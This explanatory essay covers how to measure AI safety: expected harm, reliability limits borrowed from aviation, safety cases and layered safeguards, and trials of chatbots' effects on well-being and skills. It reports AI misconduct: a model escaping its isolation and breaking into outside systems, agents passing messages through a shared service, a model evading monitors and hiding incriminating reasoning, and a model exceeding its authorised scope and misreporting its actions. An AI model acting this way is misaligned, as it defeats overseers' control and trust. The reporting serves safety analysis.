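Even an accurate failure rate doesn't tell a regulator how much harm to expect, because later failures may be worse than earlier ones. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper for a July workshop on AI governance, give a simple formula for this:

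H = εrᵗ

H is the expected harm, ε is the share of benchmark tasks on which the model misbehaves, and t is time. The factor r is how much the harm from one incident grows per unit of time, because more capable models can do more damage.

Suppose that ε starts at 1% and halves every year, while the harm from each incident triples.

| Year | Failure rate ε | Harm per incident | Expected harm H |
|---|---|---|---|
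| 0 | 1% | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 27 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 243 | 0.076 |

If failures fell by 97% over five years while the harm per incident tripled each year, benchmark scores would show steady progress, but the expected harm, H, would rise more than sevenfold. H grows whenever the harm per incident multiplies faster than the failure rate shrinks. If the harm per incident grew by only 50% a year, H would fall to about a quarter of its starting value.

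The argument therefore depends on r, but Fogelson and colleagues offer the argument as an example, not as an estimate of r. Their account of ordinary benchmark errors gives some idea of how slowly ε could fall. Under one standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If misbehaviour followed the same law and effective compute grew tenfold a year, ε would fall by about 30% a year. An increase of only 43% a year in harm per incident would then cancel the improvement. But misbehaviour may not follow that law. It could fall much faster because developers train specifically against it, but some kinds have become more common in more capable models.

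Both quantities can change at once, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra was also the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. An unauthorised action by Astra is less likely than one by Sol, but could do much more damage. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and monitoring, which can keep r down by limiting what any one incident affects.

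Few benchmarks would reveal a rise in r. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions.

### The same limit in aviation and driving

Decades ago, aircraft engineers faced failure rates too low to verify by testing. To show that a system meets their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, they would need three billion hours without such a failure, according to the rule of three. That is about 342,000 years of testing, or 342 years with a thousand computers running in parallel.

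Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined ways to avoid this much testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers could fix the faults they find and extrapolate the improvement, but the last faults are so rare that this also takes too long. They could also have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail together only once in a billion hours. But proving that the failures are independent takes about as much testing as proving the original claim.

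Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different people find the same things difficult.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a clean record should increase an observer's confidence (*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, 1993). For someone who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours will survive another t hours is

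R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer with no prior reason to trust a system, one year without failure gives a 50% chance of a second, and it takes 99 such years to reach a 99% chance of another. An observer with good reasons to trust the design can start with more confidence, but the final confidence must then rest mostly on those reasons rather than on the test record. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence, even in combination, could justify confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion for complex software.

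Aviation regulators nevertheless certify such software by combining tests with other evidence. DO-178C, the industry's standard since 2011, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must check the work. DO-178C gives no failure probability for the finished software because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimating one. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet.

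This system has an excellent record, but it relies on assumptions that may never be tested. In assessing the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation of its new flight control software, which relied on a single sensor at a time. Two crews did not regain control, and 346 people died in the crashes of 2018 and 2019.

For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier takes

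3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. More frequent harms are much easier to study. The same fleet could match the human rate of reported injuries in about two months, with 3.9 million clean miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, designed scenarios and pilot schemes, and adapting regulation as experience accumulates.

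The distinction between deaths and injuries applies to chatbots too. A developer can measure common and moderately harmful behaviour directly, but for catastrophic failures it has to rely on other evidence, which is harder to get for AI than for aviation. Nobody writes a language model's weights line by line, so engineers can't trace them back to requirements as they can with aircraft software. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, might eventually provide a substitute.

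### Safety cases for AI

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim, such as that a coding agent will not cause serious damage during internal use. It then supports this with smaller claims, each backed by evidence, such as that the agent rarely attempts anything harmful and that monitors catch most attempts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to assess compliance with future rules.

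In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such a case is hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

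OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards that could support an argument of this kind. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, lists four layers: model alignment, isolation from files and networks, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so safety depends more on alignment.

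About 300 clean tests can establish that a layer fails at most once in 100 cases, so testing three layers separately takes about 900. If the layers fail independently, harm gets through all three at most once in a million cases, a rate that would take about three million clean tests to demonstrate directly. But Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence. If one case in 10,000 defeats all three layers for a common reason, harm gets through about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times the rate calculated for independent layers.

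OpenAI encountered a common cause of this kind in July 2026, when one of its research models escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software package service. The model reached the internet through the same service, so one weakness compromised both the barrier between the agents and the barrier to the outside world.

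Alignment and monitoring may also fail together. A model that tries to do something forbidden has a reason to hide it, so the monitor is most likely to miss the cases that matter. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Astra also included less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. It attempted less misconduct overall, so alignment had improved while monitoring had weakened. Multiplying their separately measured failure rates would give a misleading result unless testers measured the monitor on attempts by a model trying to evade it.

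Incidents can still improve a safety case, for example by replacing an assumed response time with a measured one. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It now automatically stops such jobs when a monitor detects internet access, and a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

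The main danger of a safety case is that its writers set out to justify a decision already made. The British air force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. An independent reviewer who can reject the case offers some protection against this, as long as the reviewer can see the evidence as well as the argument.

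### Refusing a release

Rejecting a system can take far fewer tests than certifying it. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a model fails five of 100 representative tests. A model that met the limit would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of failing that many. Showing that a model meets the same limit would take 3,000 tests without a failure.

OpenAI used alignment tests in this way when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model was expected to power ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stays within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reports what it has done. Ray adds that the model did not check back for further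 directions. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day it published its guidelines on safety cases.

Both evaluations concern faults that undermine other safeguards. A user can't correct an agent that misreports its actions, and limits on an agent's authority are of little use if it ignores them. The new model was worse than the old one on behaviour that mattered, which was enough to make the decision without a precise estimate of how often either fault would occur in use. Because the comparison is relative, it can establish only that the predecessor was safer on these two points, not that it was safe enough.

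Using a benchmark to veto unsafe models also works less well if a developer keeps revising a model and retesting it. If each unsafe version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%. The risk is greater if the developer uses the failed tests to guide further training, since the model may learn to pass them without becoming safer elsewhere. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and replacing them after a few uses.

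## What weeks of use do to people's well-being

A system could behave consistently for years, with hardly any failures, and still be bad for its users. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that current training and evaluation pay too little attention to how chatbots affect people over time.

Developers train chatbots largely on quick judgements, such as which of two replies people like better. This assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later. Denton and colleagues call this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". A comforting reply can earn a high rating even if months of such replies would weaken the user's friendships.

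They make the same argument about thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of agency. A companion chatbot may relieve someone's loneliness this evening, but years of use may leave that person less patient with other people, who disagree and have needs of their own. They cite as a precedent recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Platforms first optimised these for clicks and likes, and later found that such signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests. The platforms then aimed for "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which a compulsive habit would also produce.

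Denton and colleagues review other people's research and report no new data. They accept that a model's behaviour is only one of several causes of the harms they describe. They argue that how much people like something in the moment is a poor guide to whether it benefits them later, and that harm builds up through repeated use. Recent trials support the first claim much better than the second.

### Five strengths of friendliness

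The most detailed test comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. To control the dose, they added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity:

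h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal activity, v is the pattern that produces relationship-seeking behaviour, and λ is its strength. They made five versions of the openly available Llama-3.1-70B, with λ ranging from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's default) to +1 (very warm and sociable). In a preliminary study with 297 people, the behaviour increased steadily with λ and the text stayed coherent.

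The two main trials had 3,534 British participants. In one, 2,028 people talked to a single version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

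The differences below are between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
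| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm versions lost 0.17 points of engagement per session, while the cold ones gained 0.19 as people got used to them. The gap therefore shrank by 0.36 points per session, and after 19 further sessions it was

11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4

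Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and faster for the warm ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as in the one-conversation trial. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so part of it may have been a reaction to the end of the study rather than a steadily growing dependence.

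Kirk and colleagues measured emotional and social health with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and the questionnaires showed no difference between the warm and cold versions. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average difference.

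The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations may fail to help people more than they directly harm them. This is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned to the trials.

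Four weeks with a warmer chatbot increased attachment but had no detectable effect on health. Attachment could still be harmful if it takes time from friends or sleep, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, but that harm might not show up in these health scores within a month.

### What ratings after one session would have shown

Developers usually collect preferences after a single interaction. A developer who tested Kirk and colleagues' chatbots that way would have found a strong preference for the warm versions over the cold ones, but about two thirds of that gap disappeared within a month. People still preferred the warm versions, so the early ratings correctly identified which versions they found more engaging. The ratings would have misled anyone who used them to judge which versions benefited people more, because warm and cold versions were practically tied on helpfulness and emotional health.

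The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) did best on engagement over the month, but it also produced the strongest attachment and the greatest desire for future AI companionship. A developer who wanted to avoid dependence might have ranked it last for the qualities that earned it the best ratings. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28, and that models have been getting warmer since 2023.

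In the one-conversation trial, warmth had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship. That effect appeared only with repeated use, so even a follow-up a month after a single conversation would not have revealed it. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update, which recorded whether users liked the replies, could not have detected such effects either.

A one-session test can also make a feature look worse than it does after repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had their answers to a long personal survey, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had no personal information. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people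 whose chatbot had no personal information. This difference had narrowed considerably by the fifth session.

The chatbot with summaries had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions probably caused the initial difference. Closeness to the chatbot increased from session to session at about the same rate in all three groups. A developer who had tested only a personalised version might have credited personalisation with an increase that came from talking to any chatbot every day.

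### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of flattery, as distinct from friendliness, with 3,075 participants. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to affirm the user's views and another to present several perspectives without taking sides. Because the model tends to flatter by default, they used a second step to remove any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies.

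The single-conversation studies suggested how flattery might affect relationships. People said they looked for emotional support and validation mainly from those close to them, but the flattering chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one. The difference was 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for validation. After talking to the flattering chatbot, people also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations.

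Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans to see whether such effects lasted. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none.

People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattery group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Both groups still preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the flattery group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). The groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent with others or in emotional well-being.

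Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points. Among those who used the flattering one, the gap was 0.13. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This does not prove that the smaller gap caused the drop, because the researchers did not vary the gap directly. They also examined a rival explanation, that flattery makes people blame others more in a quarrel. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not increase blame.

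Only one of the trial's four primary outcomes, the preference for advice from people, changed significantly. Flattery had no significant effect on how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility or how they compared themselves with the average person. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had registered it in advance. They had also chosen situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there, so the effects in ordinary use could be smaller. The effects could also be larger, since people use commercial chatbots for much longer than three weeks and many remember earlier conversations.

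In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Training on those choices would favour the version that left people slightly less satisfied with their friends, which is close to what Denton and colleagues fear.

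Akbulut and colleagues found a related change after only five days. People in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot knew their survey answers did not. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether talking to one caused the change.

### Better or worse than what?

Whether a chatbot appears to help depends a good deal on what people would otherwise be doing. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed emotional topics with a chatbot, while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same topics. People were happier right after the conversations than after writing, especially for topics such as depression or guilt. The chatbot reflected the user's mood but remained more positive, and during conversations about negative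 topics people gradually adopted its tone.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some sought advice on health, careers or relationships, and the others discussed hobbies. Right afterwards, the advice group felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but two to three weeks later the groups no longer differed. These findings are compatible with the earlier study's, because talking to a chatbot about depression may be better than writing about it alone and still less cheerful than talking about a hobby.

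About 76% of people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot later said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. People who followed the advice also reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was equally true of hobby advice. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better. The trial found that personal advice was no better than talking about hobbies with the same chatbot, but since everyone used a chatbot, it can't show whether either is better than not using one.

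*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voices with open, personal or impersonal topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot.

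Participants who spent more time with the chatbot also ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. This is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. For example, someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more.

The comparisons between versions are stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. At equal usage, people with the voice versions were less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less dependent on the chatbot, but both advantages faded among heavy users. Adjusting for usage complicates these comparisons, because the voice versions led people to talk for longer.

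### A helpful app and a harmless companion

Some chatbots may improve well-being, particularly if they are designed to encourage contact with other people. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot asks about the user's mood, talks briefly and suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone. For six weeks, 486 students at three American institutions either had the app or stayed on a waiting list.

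By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotions than those on the waiting list (d = 0.33). Their sense of belonging and resilience had also improved more. Their mindfulness and general flourishing held steady, but declined in the waiting-list group. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative emotions, perhaps because most of the students were not unwell and used it for only 5 to 20 minutes a week.

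Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster in the group using the app than in the group on the waiting list. Without the waiting-list group, Cachia and colleagues might have credited the app with the entire decline. Fang and colleagues' trial has no such comparison group.

The trial's control group was a waiting list, so students may have felt better simply because they were taking part in something. The statistical evidence is also modest. Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes, and the significant differences in trends have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but a strict correction for that many tests would require about 0.004. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. Still, the trial is evidence against the idea that regular chatbot use must weaken relationships.

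Companion chatbots are a harder case, because their makers design them to be friends. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion, or playing word games. Word games are a better comparison than a waiting list, since both groups had a daily task on a screen. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. Replika users felt a stronger desire for company and support during the first two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

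The trial could easily have missed a small effect, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a trial needs roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group. For d = 0.2, about the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found for flattery, that means 400 people per group. Guingrich and Graziano had 78 and 77 people who finished, enough to detect only effects of about 0.45 or more. Their result is good evidence against a large average harm from ten minutes a day, but not against a small one.

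The trial also shows why researchers can't simply ask people whether a chatbot has helped them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had improved their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But their scores on a standard social health questionnaire were not significantly related to how humanlike they found it.

### Two weeks without AI

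As more people use chatbots regularly, researchers will find it harder to recruit newcomers, but they can ask existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

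Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in that group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. They did not report spending significantly less time on work. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of asking ChatGPT. Two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. However, two weeks without AI had no significant effect on mood or on broader measures of well-being.

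This result extends the problem beyond flattery and simulated friendship. If people ask a chatbot about a recipe instead of calling a relative, it can make them slightly lonelier even though its answers are correct and useful. This could happen with a perfect score on a sycophancy benchmark and nothing wrong with any single reply.

The estimate is uncertain. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who expected to become more sociable may have made an effort to be. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, which excludes people who depend on it most. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, where less money was at stake. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results after adjusting for the difference in completion rates.

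Their follow-up checked self-reports against usage records, which is unusual. People from the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the others, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records that about half of all participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. The records come from fewer people and cover only ChatGPT, so they don't prove the reports wrong, but they do raise doubts about relying on memory alone. Nearly all the evidence on loneliness, satisfaction and time with friends is also self-reported.

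### A few hours of use and a year of it

Participants in these trials spent little time with the chatbots. The times below either are measured averages or follow from the instructions participants received.

| Trial | Time with the chatbot | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | A chat about hobbies |
| Cachia and colleagues | 0.5 to 2 hours over six weeks | A waiting list |
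| Akbulut and colleagues | 1.3 to 1.7 hours over five days | The same chatbot without personal information |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1.7 to 3.3 hours over four weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | About 2.5 hours over four weeks | Other voices and topics |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 3.3 hours over three weeks | Word games |

Someone who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day, the minimum for entering Zhao and colleagues' trial, spends about 90 hours a year on it. Trials of two or three hours can't show what 90 hours will do, and extrapolating their trends is risky. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the engagement advantage of the warm versions would disappear after about 32 sessions if it kept shrinking at the same rate, but it might equally level off. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise leave open whether the effects of flattery would grow or level off.

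There is some indirect evidence that length of use matters. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, whereas the time they spent on AI each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. However, early users may also differ from later ones in other ways.

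*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period, with two surveys of Character.AI users about a year apart. It links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. This fits Denton and colleagues' argument. But nobody assigned the participants to use or avoid companions, so people whose social lives were already deteriorating may have turned to chatbots for that reason.

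Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The analysis corrects for this by modelling who was likely to return, but the correction depends on how accurate that model is. The longest study is therefore weaker evidence of cause than the short trials, although its results were similar when the researchers left out 108 people who had stopped using chatbots.

### Small averages and serious harm to a few

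An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations would hardly be noticeable in one person's life. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such effects can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. That is reasonable if the effects are real and last, but the same reasoning applies to small benefits, such as those of the Flourish app.

An average near zero can also conceal serious harm to a minority. If a share s of users each loses an amount of well-being a, and nobody else is affected, the average falls by

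s × a

If 5% of users each lost one standard deviation, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just within the range that Kirk and colleagues could not rule out for emotional health. If 1% did, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for a trial the size of theirs to detect. Luettgau and colleagues estimate the number of GPT-4o users at 800 million, and 1% of that is eight million people.

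Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked at individual participants. For 23% of them, attachment to the chatbot increased while enjoyment of it declined, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warm chatbots were combined with personal topics. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and it could include people whose ratings changed only slightly or who were mainly sad that the study was ending. Still, people's reactions differed widely, which can't be seen from a single average.

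Luettgau and colleagues used a measure closer to clinical practice. They counted the people whose answers about depression or anxiety crossed a standard threshold for concern, or got clearly worse, between the conversation and the follow-up. This happened to about 6% to 8% of people in every group, including those who had only discussed hobbies, so the advice is unlikely to have caused much of it. But if the nine groups were of equal size, only about 256 people discussed hobbies, and the difference in rates has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The study could therefore have missed an additional deterioration in 1% or 2% of people.

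None of these trials could detect much rarer reactions. No one among Luettgau and colleagues' 2,302 participants reported harmful or distressing content, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 770. The researchers also used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one. Partly for ethical and safety reasons, the researchers chose a single, short conversation, so the trial excluded the long conversations with people in crisis that have caused the most serious concern.

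## Effects on skills and on society

A chatbot can affect what people are able to do without it, even if it leaves their mood and friendships unchanged. Suppose a pupil solves 60 of 100 problems alone and 90 with an assistant. After a month of practising with the assistant, she solves 50 alone, while classmates who practised without help now solve 70. The assistant helped her solve 30 more problems while she was using it, but left her able to solve 20 fewer alone than if she had practised without it.

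A benchmark of helpful answers grades the assistant's replies, so at best it predicts the 90. It can even favour the worse teacher, because a grader that rewards complete and correct solutions will score them above a hint that makes the pupil think. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from learning. Mondal and Bhardwaj attribute six of their 28 disappointing deployments to evaluators who confused the two.

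Data on how people use AI are similarly limited. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether they are learning new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning across society, and nobody has the data to determine whether it is.

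### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured both quantities in an experiment. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, and gave them two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Screen recordings confirmed that participants followed the rules. This check was necessary because 35% of the group without AI in an early pilot had used it anyway.

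According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by those averages. The gap is substantial either way (d = 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70% of the time.

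The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But the assistant helped more people finish the second task. All 26 members of the AI group completed it, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, whereas the AI group ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference. The gap matters for safety because people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its mistakes.

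Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Group averages were 24% to 39% for people who let it write or repair everything, and 65% to 86% for those who asked about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose their own approach, so these comparisons are observational, and more curious people may both ask better questions and learn more. The groups were also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people.

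The participants had little reason to learn the Trio library. They received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, and the experiment took about an hour. A programmer who needed Trio at work might study it more carefully, with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin expected a larger loss from coding agents, which edit the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web game resembling noughts and crosses. One group had the agent, while the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

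People who used the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.8). When everyone then had to extend their game with only the limited chatbot, the agent group did slightly better because it started from better code. Once the analysis adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent group did worse. This adjusted result is weaker evidence than the direct comparison because code quality was measured after random assignment, so the drop in understanding is better supported.

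When they used the agent, novices and experienced students submitted equally accurate games, but the experienced students understood theirs better. An employer who saw only the finished games could not have told the two groups apart. The students noticed that they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

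### Fractions and reading after the assistant is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for the same effect outside programming. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans, one group solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three more problems. Participants could skip a problem and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

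The rates below are for those last three problems, which nobody solved with AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

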